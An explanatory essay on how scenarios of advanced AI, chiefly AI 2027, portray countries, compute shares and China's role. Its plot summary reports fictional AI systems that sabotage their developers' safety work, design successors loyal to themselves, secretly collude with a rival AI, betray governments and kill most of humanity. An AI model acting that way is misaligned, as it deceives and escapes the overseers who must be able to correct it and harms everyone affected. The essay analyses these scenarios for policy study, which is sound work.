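# How scenarios of advanced AI risk represent different countries, regions and political movements

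## What are scenarios of advanced AI, and how can they represent countries?

A scenario of advanced AI describes a course of future events in which AI systems become far more capable than they are today. Research groups, think tanks and governments write such scenarios to work out how powerful systems might be developed, who would control them and what could go wrong. Many centre on one or two American companies and a Chinese rival, and give the rest of the world a minor role or leave it out. Readers in Delhi or Nairobi may fairly ask whether a future shaped by so few actors could happen.

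*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone in any country with enough hardware can then run and modify the model, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies.

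*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, has no agreed definition. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it may follow soon after AGI. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Its speed matters for geopolitics because a takeoff lasting several years would give parliaments time to legislate and latecomers time to buy chips. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also considers a "discontinuous" takeoff, in which a leading developer goes from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence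 in less than a month, too quickly for most governments to do anything useful.

### Scenarios, forecasts and plans

A forecast attaches a probability to an event, for instance a 20% chance that an AI system passes some defined test by 2030. The forecaster has to pin the event down, and the wording can move the answer a long way. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give both figures. (Language models did most of the drafting of that RAND report, under human direction and fact-checking.)

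A scenario describes how events might unfold and need not include a probability. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate change, distinguishes scenarios, which are alternative images of the future without likelihoods, from forecasts, which are statements about the most likely outcome. The IPCC's *Glossary S* also requires a scenario to rest on a coherent and internally consistent set of assumptions about what drives events.

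*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) retells the standard example of scenario planning, which comes from the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, Shell's planning group wrote scenarios ranging from one in which oil-producing states restricted supply to one in which no crisis came and growth continued. When the 1973 embargo began, the company's leadership had already thought through the disruption. The planners had needed to picture the producing states as governments that might choose to sell less, even if they didn't call an embargo likely. The exercise therefore depended on how the scenarios portrayed countries as well as on what they said about oil.

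Detail makes a scenario less like a forecast, because each added uncertain event lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. Suppose a story has twenty turning points, and each has a 90% chance of going as written, given that the earlier ones did. The chance that all twenty do is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. Adding three decisions by India at the same odds lowers the chance to about 9%. Added detail can therefore make a story a truer picture of the world but a less probable sequence of events. Eli Lifland, one of the writers of the scenario *AI 2027*, said on the technical podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague claims are more likely to be true, but working things out in detail yields specific hypotheses that people can examine.

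Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, argues against relying on forecasts alone because their record on AI is poor. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament on existential risks, skilled forecasters and subject experts argued for months, but their views on AI did not converge. The organisation recommends testing each strategy against several plausible futures and using forecasts to judge which of those futures deserve more weight. Sarma and colleagues also recommend combining scenarios with forecasts. A forecast of 20% on its own gives an official little idea whether a given policy would change that probability, so they propose conditional questions, such as how timelines change under different diplomatic choices.

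A plan is different again, because it commits somebody to doing something. American emergency planners, for instance, used 15 national planning scenarios to derive a list of the capabilities the country needed. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites that case and argues that existing AI scenarios are underused because nobody turns them into statements of what a government must be able to do. Most governments face an earlier obstacle. An Indonesian ministry, for example, can derive very little from a scenario in which Indonesia never acts.

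### Four forms

The single detailed story is the form of scenario that has drawn the most attention. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company and its Chinese competitor to two alternative endings. Its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, told the Lawfare podcast that it is one of many possible futures, the one that seemed most likely to the team. He said that with unlimited time they would have portrayed a whole range. In a story like this, a country is a character, which can have motives and a history if the author provides them.

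A scenario set is a group of scenarios built together to differ on chosen uncertainties. For *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the Centre for Future Generations chose nine yes-or-no conditions, which allow 512 combinations, and reduced these to a few families of scenarios with names such as Plateau, Diplomacy and Arms Race. Such a set represents countries partly through its conditions. One of the nine is that the United States has a narrow lead over China, and another is that both governments have launched huge projects to outpace each other. A third is a binding safety agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU. No other country is named in the nine conditions, though the year-by-year narratives can include more.

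In a simulation game, people play the actors, and their choices determine the outcome. The usual example is Intelligence Rising, where participants play governments and AI companies. Games also inform the other forms of scenario, as about 25 tabletop exercises did for *AI 2027*. In a game, a country is represented by the participants who play it, so a country that nobody plays cannot do anything unexpected.

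The last form is the numerical model, which represents a country as a set of equations. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the economies of China and the United States. It fits growth curves to the number of what it calls AI agents in each country between 2014 and 2023, then raises China's growth rate over time, assuming that Chinese policy will be effective. In the model, more agents lead to wider use of AI and higher output. The simulation is useful for seeing how much the results depend on that growth rate, but it is not evidence that Beijing will adopt such a policy or that the policy would work, because the model assumes both.

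### What a scenario is for

Writers of scenarios may want to predict, explore or persuade, and each aim calls for a different set of actors. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenarios by what the user needs to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. The first two types correspond to prediction and exploration, and the third is closer to planning. Persuasion is not a separate type, but any of the three can be used to persuade.

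An author who wants to predict can leave out a country that will probably not matter. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that he was trying to guess what would happen, whereas most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point. An omission from such a scenario should be judged by whether the author guessed correctly about that country's influence.

Exploratory scenarios need a wider range of actors, including some who will probably do nothing of note but could change the outcome if they did. When an exploratory set leaves out a future, that does not necessarily mean the future was judged unlikely. For example, the Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse because, it said, misuse matters more to policymakers.

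A persuasive scenario has to give its audience a role. A European minister who reads a story in which Europe has no choices will reasonably conclude that there is nothing they can do. The roles a scenario gives to countries can also do harm. Rendall and colleagues warn that a narrative of two superpowers locked in an AI race has already taken hold, although in their view China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They urge the United States to avoid provoking such a race. If they are right, a story about only two countries may help cause the race it describes.

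In practice, a scenario can combine these aims. *AI 2027* says it is neither a recommendation nor an exhortation, but it is also meant to start a conversation about steering towards good futures, and it adds a second ending to show a more hopeful course.

### A scale of representation

A scenario that mentions India may refer to it only in passing or may have its government change the ending. The five-step scale below distinguishes these levels of involvement. It was made for this comparison and doesn't come from a published source, and the examples are invented.

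1. Absent: the story moves between San Francisco and Beijing, and India never comes up.
2. Backdrop: AI agents take over the work of Indian outsourcing firms and millions of programmers lose their jobs, but nothing later in the story depends on it.
3. Reacts to others: Washington offers chips to countries that keep Chinese models off their networks, and Delhi accepts the terms.
4. Decides for itself: Delhi turns the offer down and backs an open-weight model that dozens of other countries adopt, which breaks the American company's hold on their markets.
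5. Decides through internal politics: the cabinet wants the American chips, but job losses in Bengaluru have cost it a state election and a coalition partner threatens to walk out, so it rejects the deal in order to survive.

A country's place on the scale is the highest step it reaches anywhere in the scenario. The third and fourth steps are usually the hardest to tell apart, and it helps to ask who set the options. At the third step, India answers yes or no to a question from the United States. At the fourth, it pursues an aim of its own, and others have to adjust. A country reaches the fifth step only if the scenario shows people inside it who want different things and the outcome depends on which of them prevails. The scale works equally well for a bloc such as the EU or a political movement with factions.

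A scenario's form limits which step a country can reach. In a game where the player representing India has real freedom to act, India starts at the fourth step, and it can reach the fifth if a team of players with conflicting briefs represents it. In a model where the modeller fixes growth rates in advance, a country can account for a tenth of world output and still be backdrop.

Placing a country on a high step doesn't mean a scenario is accurate. A scenario can include a cabinet crisis in India and still get Indian politics completely wrong, and a predictive scenario that leaves India at the second step may turn out to be correct.

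### Where the compute is

Scenarios that feature only a few countries have a basis in where AI compute is located. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates from customs and production records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself (*Geopolitics of AI*, figures from October 2026). Negele and colleagues find that Europe hosts about 5%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

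Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This explains much of the geographic distribution of compute. Germany, Japan and France used to be leaders in high-performance computing but now play marginal roles. Epoch AI attributes this shift largely to the growing dominance of big technology companies, most of them American.

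The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia's products make up over 60% of global AI compute, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. American export controls restrict which chips China can buy and hamper its efforts to make its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Forecasters don't expect this pattern to change soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will own around 15% of the world's compute, Europe 5% and all other countries outside the United States 11%, leaving the United States with a little under 70%.

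China's share is the least certain of these numbers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses two independent methods, which both give the equivalent of roughly 2.8 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that serves as the common unit), but it claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. The uncertainty arises partly because chips are smuggled and partly because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a data centre's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented machines overseas supply about a fifth of China's compute. A US rule of 16 November 2026 now requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than a small cluster's worth, and to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or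 Brazil.

How strictly those five countries police the chips that cross their borders affects how much compute China can use, though none of the five would rank high in compute themselves. Taiwan's influence comes far more from its chip factories than from its data centres. *Middle power* is the usual term for a state other than the United States or China that has this kind of leverage, whether through markets, chips, energy, talent or diplomacy. The *Global South* is a looser label for the mostly lower-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, many of them former colonies. It is more a political grouping than a geographical one, and it overlaps with the middle powers, since India belongs to both.

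## Which countries and regions appear in the best-known scenarios?

In *AI 2027*, the most widely discussed scenario of advanced AI, the United States and China make almost every important decision. Russia attempts a theft, European leaders demand a pause, and the British government learns late what an American company has built. Leaving these other countries out would change little in either of the scenario's two endings.

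### OpenBrain and DeepCent

AI 2027 begins in mid-2025 with AI agents that are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds the largest data centres in the world and uses its models mainly to speed up AI research. Its fictional Chinese competitor, DeepCent, has far fewer chips. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI research into a collective led by DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights (the trained parameters) of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. By running 300,000 copies of it, the company makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

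Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives, which must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using the model while DeepCent is only two months behind. The story then branches depending on how the committee votes.

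In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 gains the American government's trust. Agent-5 also secretly reaches an understanding with China's AI, which is also misaligned. Both countries arm themselves with AI-designed weapons, then sign a peace deal that the two AIs have arranged for their own benefit. The deal produces a joint AI, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

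In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers shut down Agent-4 and build models whose reasoning they can read, while the President gives OpenBrain the computing power of other American AI companies to keep it ahead of China. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty in 2028. This time the American AI is aligned and reports everything to the White House, while the Chinese AI betrays its own government. Around 2030, protests in China turn into a bloodless coup that the AIs on both sides have planned for years, and elections follow. Countries then join a world government under the United Nations name but "obvious US control".

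### The rest of the world

Russia is the most active of the other countries. It tries to steal Agent-2 at about the same time as China, but it has waited too long and hasn't infiltrated the right places. Its spies regularly obtain American algorithmic secrets, but these are of little use because Russia has no major AI project. In the slowdown ending, Russia expresses resentment and hints at "strategic countermeasures", but nothing comes of them.

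In AI 2027, Britain has an agreement with OpenBrain that gives its AI safety institute access to new models before deployment. OpenBrain takes "deployment" to mean release outside the company, keeps its best models in-house and tells the British government nothing about them. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the scenario's notes that the EU is no better informed, because OpenBrain hasn't released those models there either. In August 2027, the White House finally gives useful information and limited access to Agent-3 to its partners in Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It wants to build goodwill in case of a conflict. The allies don't bargain for this access or do anything with it.

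Taiwan is essential to the plot of AI 2027 but has no say in events. Its chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80% of American AI chips. Chinese officials discuss a blockade or an invasion, and the United States and China both move military forces around the island. In the slowdown ending, the treaty requires chip factories to switch to tamper-evident chips that can run only approved AI systems. Most of the important factories are presumably in Taiwan, but nobody in the story asks the Taiwanese government for its consent.

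The scenario describes whole continents in one sentence. In February 2028, also in the slowdown ending, some European leaders call for an independent AI effort, but Europe still lacks the capabilities. The Middle East, Africa and South America "watch uneasily" as they recognise their growing irrelevance. A year later, basic incomes and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries. The race ending includes even less about the rest of the world, which looks on in horror as the two powers arm, and later accepts zones full of robots and factories because early investors have become so rich. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which all have important parts of the chip industry, don't appear in the story.

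On the five-step scale, Taiwan, the Five Eyes allies and the three southern regions are backdrop. The United States clearly reaches the fifth step, because a divided committee decides its course by two votes. China reaches it more narrowly, when hawks in the Communist Party persuade a reluctant leader to commit to the race.

### The October summits

Other countries act together only once, just after the leak. America's allies are outraged to learn that the United States has been placating them by showing them obsolete models. European leaders accuse it of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The coalition includes several nuclear powers, among them China, the only other country with a leading AI project.

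The summits in *AI 2027* don't alter either ending. They take place before the story splits, so they can't explain why the committee votes to continue in one ending and to slow down in the other, and neither ending mentions them again. The stated causes of the slowdown vote are immense public pressure and the committee's own fear of misalignment. The public here appears to be American, since the preceding pages describe congressional subpoenas and a poll of Americans. In the race ending, the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive and the fear of losing to China prevails.

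China repeatedly asks for a pause for its own reasons. In the race ending, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty, but OpenBrain's management argues that the US President shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees. In the slowdown ending, diplomats consider a joint pause, a shared research project and an international regulator, but the two governments adopt none of these.

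A failed summit is plausible, because governments often demand things they cannot enforce. But no government in the story attempts enforcement, such as by threatening to withhold chips, close a market to OpenBrain or restrict American data centres on its territory, so readers cannot tell whether such threats would have failed. Europe, India and Israel therefore reach the third step only on a generous reading, because their reactions do not affect later events.

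Foreign influence reaches the committee by one indirect route. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have spent years trying to turn Americans against AI, and they add to the backlash after the leak. That backlash is one of the stated causes of the slowdown vote. One could place Russia on the fourth step for this reason, although the bots only amplify anger that the leak set off. Oddly, Russia's bots still affect the outcome more than a summit of half the world's major powers does.

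### Why so few countries act

Kokotajlo and his co-authors invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out an existing company. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the same reason for DeepCent, and add that they consider DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others to have strong AGI projects. Their notes give no similar reason for the choice of countries, but states in the story generally have influence if they have a frontier AI project and the compute to run it. Russia can't use the secrets it steals because it has no frontier project, and Europe's call for independence fails because its AI isn't good enough.

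The same rule excludes most of the American government from the scenario. OpenBrain wants to stay on good terms with the White House because it sees the executive branch as practically the only actor that can still stop it. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to do so. All of this depends heavily on a fast takeoff. If Agent-4 arrived three years after Agent-2 instead of about eight months, Congress would have time to hold hearings and pass a law, and Europe would have time to build data centres.

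The compute figures in *AI 2027* fit the rule less well. In August 2027, American companies hold 70% of the world's AI compute and China holds 10%. That leaves about 20% for everyone else, twice China's share, though it would be spread over many countries and hard to combine. Even within the United States, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that OpenBrain couldn't easily use about 20 of the 70 percentage points, because the chips sit in small clusters, do critical work or lack the necessary security. Political division is a good reason to expect the rest of the world to have less influence than China, but not to assume it has none.

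In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee wonders in March 2028 whether its AI should balance everyone's interests, and whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans. Its members mostly avoid the question. By then the committee consists of ten to twenty technology executives and government officials, including the President. An appendix leaves open whether they later give up their power or use it to end democracy. The ending also puts the world government under American control, so people elsewhere, such as a farmer in Kenya, would depend on the outcome of a struggle among committee members they had no vote in choosing.

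### The missing American companies

AI 2027 also simplifies the American side by having one company, OpenBrain, represent the industry. Its domestic rivals together hold about half of the world's AI compute, which is two and a half times as much as OpenBrain has and five times as much as China has. In July 2027 these rivals release models that are nearly as good as OpenBrain's were in January. They also press for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the President is already on OpenBrain's side. They play no further part in the race ending.

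In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five leading rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. The heads of the rival companies agree to this in return for a place in the new leadership.

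Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that this depends heavily on goodwill. They write that if the chief executives resisted, the takeover would be "a huge political and legal nightmare", but suggest that the government could perhaps buy them off. In the slowdown ending no company sues, and all accept token payments for very valuable chips. If one of the five executives instead went to court and won a three-month delay, that could change the ending, because DeepCent's models are by then about as capable as OpenBrain's, and OpenBrain's only large advantage is the compute it has just taken over. No European government changes the ending in the scenario.

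More companies would also give other countries more choices. With a single American supplier, Europe has to wait for whatever Washington allows it to have. If there were a second, a European government denied OpenBrain's best models could offer that company cheap electricity or a large public contract in return for early access. The company might welcome the help against a stronger competitor.

The defence of the simpler story is that small leads grow quickly once AI does the research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the general argument that when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the gap between the leader and the others can only widen. *AI 2027* illustrates how soon a company half a year behind could stop mattering. In that scenario, Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms in January 2027.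 If the rivals' July models do the same for them, a rival makes three months' worth of progress in August, while OpenBrain, by then working at 25 times the normal speed, makes 25 months' worth.

This is a reasonable defence, but it applies to China as well. DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026, much like the American rivals, and only two months behind in August 2027, largely because it stole Agent-2 and kept a spy inside OpenBrain. Without the theft, OpenBrain's closest competitors might well have been American, and the committee would have found it harder to justify the race by pointing to Beijing. The contest between two countries therefore depends on a single successful act of espionage, and on the assumption that no American company manages anything similar.

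### Earlier and alternative casts

The two-power story is older than *AI 2027*. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and argued that a lead of only months could be decisive. In the main passages, which Amadori and colleagues quote, he describes China as a formidable adversary with a clear path to putting up a serious fight. He wants the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is obvious that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology.

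The essays argue for a policy as much as they describe a scenario, and the policy determines each country's role. Amadori and colleagues note that such hopes rely on a coalition of democracies aligned with the United States staying ahead. The allies strengthen the American side, and the adversaries eventually choose between accepting its terms and losing. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American government follows a similar strategy, and the result is human extinction. The same countries matter in both works, but the works differ on whether the winner could control the AI it had built.

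Authors can include a broader set of roles when they start from political responses to AI rather than from a plot. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four trajectories the world could follow and about 400 research questions they raise. In each trajectory, a different group has the power to decide. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that considers human extinction the likely result of present AI development.

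In the *US National Project*, which draws on Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. Other countries try to keep up, or join the project if the United States lets them. In *Light-Touch*, which resembles the present, private companies make most decisions and governments do little. Barnett and Scher expect companies to release very capable open models on this path, which would let many more people, including terrorists, use the technology.

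The third trajectory is *Threat of Sabotage*, in which countries slow down each other's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them. It works only if companies' security is good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but not foreign governments, which must be able to see a rival's progress and interrupt it. To matter in this scenario, a state would plausibly need skilled hackers and a willingness to take risks, but not a frontier model of its own. Russia, which fails at everything except propaganda in *AI 2027*, might be one of the main powers.

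Barnett and Scher favour the fourth, *Off Switch and Halt*. In it, governments first build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development, and later use them for a worldwide moratorium that could last decades. How many countries would have to take part is one of their open questions. A country with few chips could matter a great deal if companies moved their data centres there to escape the rules.

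Barnett and Scher rate the halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war. They rate the US National Project as high-risk for loss of control, war and lock-in (harmful values or a bad regime becoming permanent). These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who advocate a halt, and other analysts could rate the trajectories differently. The trajectories are also sketches, written largely for American national security officials. The executive summary names no state except the United States. It calls the others "countries" or "great powers", so a reader has to work out what India or Brazil would do.

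The following table places these casts on the five-step scale. For the four trajectories, the steps apply to types of actor.

| Scenario | Date | Who decides (steps 4–5) | Who reacts (step 3) | Who is backdrop or absent (steps 1–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | United States (5); China (5, narrowly) | European leaders, Russia, India, Israel | Backdrop: Taiwan, Five Eyes allies, Middle East, Africa, South America. Absent: Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands |
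| *Situational Awareness* | 2024 | United States; China, until it is clearly losing | Allied democracies; adversaries who receive an offer | States in neither camp, which don't help to set the terms |
| US National Project (Barnett and Scher) | May 2025 | The American government | Countries that try to keep up or join | All others, unnamed |
| Light-Touch (Barnett and Scher) | May 2025 | AI companies | Governments | Countries without AI companies, unnamed |
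| Threat of Sabotage (Barnett and Scher) | May 2025 | States able to detect and disrupt AI projects | States and companies whose projects are under threat | States without such abilities, unnamed |
| Off Switch and Halt (Barnett and Scher) | May 2025 | Governments that build and enforce the halt | AI companies; governments under pressure to join | Depends on how many countries the halt requires |

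How many countries and regions appear in a scenario depends largely on what its author believes superintelligence can do. Amadori and colleagues divide expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI can easily neutralise every other country's defences, so only the leaders in the race matter. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence, and after that no government matters. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much of human work without overturning the existing economic and geopolitical order.

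*Situational Awareness* follows the dominance doctrine. The race ending of *AI 2027* illustrates the extinction doctrine, and its slowdown ending comes close to American dominance. None of these stories follows the replacement doctrine, under which the usual sources of national power, such as markets, minerals, armies and votes at the United Nations, would keep most of their value. Readers who find that doctrine convincing should expect many more countries to shape the outcome. A scenario based on either of the other two doctrines can still give Taiwan or the EU an important role, but only early on. In *AI 2027*, that would mean before the autumn of 2027, while OpenBrain still needs more chips and the committee has not yet voted.

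## How do scenarios portray China, and how well does the portrayal fit?

*AI 2027*'s estimate of Chinese computing power has held up well, but there is much less evidence so far for the scenario's account of the government taking over the country's AI companies to join a race. The theft of an American model and the offer of a pause are set in 2027, so nobody can check them yet.

### China's chips

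In the scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. That is equivalent to 3 million H100s, twice as much as a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million H100 equivalents it gains over the year, about 800,000 come from 2 million Huawei chips, 450,000 from smuggled Nvidia systems, and 250,000 from roughly a million weaker chips that China imports legally. Chinese-made chips are about three years behind the best that TSMC makes for American companies, and the mix of chip types is harder to run efficiently.

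The total is close to Epoch AI's 10% and ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk's estimate is so rough that the match may be partly luck.

The breakdown looks less accurate. If China's share of world compute stayed at 12% while the total doubled in a year, the world added about 12.5 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei supplied more than 6% of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, which would make its share of world production even smaller. The two periods differ by six months, but the comparison suggests that the scenario overestimates how much Chinese factories can produce.

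The breakdown also doesn't include rented chips, although ChinaTalk estimates that machines overseas supply about a fifth of China's compute. If Epoch AI's 10% covers only hardware inside China, adding rentals on that scale would raise the share to about 12.5%, very close to the scenario's figure.

China therefore seems to depend more on foreign hardware than it does in the story, which gives other countries some influence over what it can build. In *AI 2027*, export controls are a matter between Washington and Beijing. The United States tightens them in August 2027 and, in the slowdown ending, again in December, when it also requires chips to carry location tracking. The real American rule of November 2026 came earlier and also covers data centres in third countries. The scenario does not address how strictly Malaysia or Indonesia would enforce such a rule.

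### The lag

The notes to *AI 2027* show how hard it is to measure a gap like DeepCent's six-month lag behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, only a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months and already had a model about as good as R1 before o1's release. Release dates understate China's lag whenever American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese ones do. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house from 2027, so outsiders would be unable to see the gap just as it became important.

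Public measurements are consistent with a six-month lag. Epoch AI compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. At the start of 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. A three-year average can't confirm a forecast for a single summer, but it makes six months a reasonable guess.

People confuse China's lag with the lag of open-weight models because Chinese companies publish many of their strongest models, so both measures often rest on the same systems. China's lag is the time between the best American model and the best Chinese one, open or closed. The open-weight lag is the time between the best model of any kind and the best one that anybody can download, whichever country it comes from. If the American company with the best model published it tomorrow, the open-weight lag would vanish, but Chinese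 developers would be no better at training models. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its models, the open-weight lag could grow while China's stayed the same. The open-weight lag shows what a ministry in Nairobi could run on its own machines, while the White House needs to know China's lag to judge how long it could pause without losing its lead.

Even an accurate estimate of China's lag in months can understate the gap once AI does the research. In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind, and its models speed up research 10 times, while OpenBrain's speed it up 25 times. At that speed, OpenBrain would make 50 months' worth of ordinary progress in two months. DeepCent would need five months to make the same progress, and by then OpenBrain would be much further ahead.

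### A national project

In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at first cares about manufacturing and distrusts software companies. In mid-2026 hawks in the party convince him that China can't ignore the race to AGI, and he begins to nationalise AI research.

At first the companies only exchange ideas. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and divide tasks between their data centres, and over about a year the best researchers join a collective that DeepCent leads. A Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant houses a huge new data centre, with secure offices and homes for the researchers. The collective uses almost half of China's AI compute from the start, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone.

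By late 2026 there was no public sign that Beijing had merged its AI companies or made them share their models. This doesn't refute the scenario, in which the merger is not complete until 2027. Outsiders might also miss an early exchange of ideas, though they would be less likely to miss a construction site as large as the one in the scenario.

Published Chinese policy puts more emphasis than the scenario does on adopting AI widely. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government. It sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The scenario's General Secretary wants roughly the same thing until the hawks change his mind. A government with this aim also has a reason to keep chips spread across the economy, whereas the scenario's government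 sends nearly all of them to one place.

China could pursue AI Plus and still be interested in superintelligence. Wide use of AI pays for data centres, and Chinese companies may have aims that the state has not adopted, as American companies do. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies working towards superintelligence, and cite its chief executive as saying that AGI is now the company's primary objective. In *AI 2027*, the difference between state and company aims has little effect on the plot. A note mentions that some companies don't want to give all their compute to the national effort, which is one reason why the zone doesn't get every new chip at first, but its share passes 90% by the end of 2026.

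The scenario also leaves out China's regulators. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and data, and services that can sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material. The rules mostly cover what chatbots tell the public and don't require developers to show that they can control a superhuman system, but they already let Beijing delay a product or punish a company without nationalising anything.

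In the slowdown ending, safety in China depends on a single decision by the party leadership. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. It has even less expertise in alignment than OpenBrain had the previous August. The party "succumbs to wishful thinking" and orders DeepCent to use a quick method. A safety agency with the power to refuse would have made this decision harder and might have changed it.

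### The theft and the offer of a pause

In AI 2027, China's leaders expect to get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, because the company will notice and improve its security. They can take Agent-1 in 2026, or wait for a better model and risk being locked out. They wait, and their spies and hackers steal Agent-2 in February 2027. The US President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. The attacks do little damage because DeepCent's development zone, which by then holds 40% of China's AI compute, has no outside connections.

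The stolen model narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In August, China approaches American diplomats about arms control, without success. In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind by November. The General Secretary wants a pause because he understands that the United States could use advanced AI to overthrow his government, and because China's own safety researchers have frightened him with evidence of misalignment. He is the only leader in that ending who acts on a warning about misalignment. The American President turns down his offer on OpenBrain's advice.

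These scenes make China more than a villain. They also depend on assumptions about the Chinese leadership that critics dispute in opposite directions.

### Does the scenario underrate China?

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, gives the reviewer's own views rather than the institute's. The reviewer admires the scenario but expects China to be "more impressive/scary". The reviewer also rejects the idea that China suddenly "wakes up" in mid-2026, because societies usually change their minds gradually unless something dramatic happens. The reviewer thinks Chinese leaders generally like to be fast followers, who would build data centres to match the West, use spies to collect algorithmic secrets, and accept being slightly behind for now. They would be less keen to sacrifice agents inside American companies to steal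 a set of model weights, and the reviewer doubts that they would have done so by February 2027.

Such a China could still catch up. The reviewer expects no leading American company to get far ahead of the others, because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish their results. If China did merge its laboratories, about six months of joint work could bring it level with the United States, or ahead of it, by August 2027, with fewer chips but better algorithms. Reports of a Chinese lead might then push the White House to start merging American companies. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the United States is still ahead when it decides whether to slow down.

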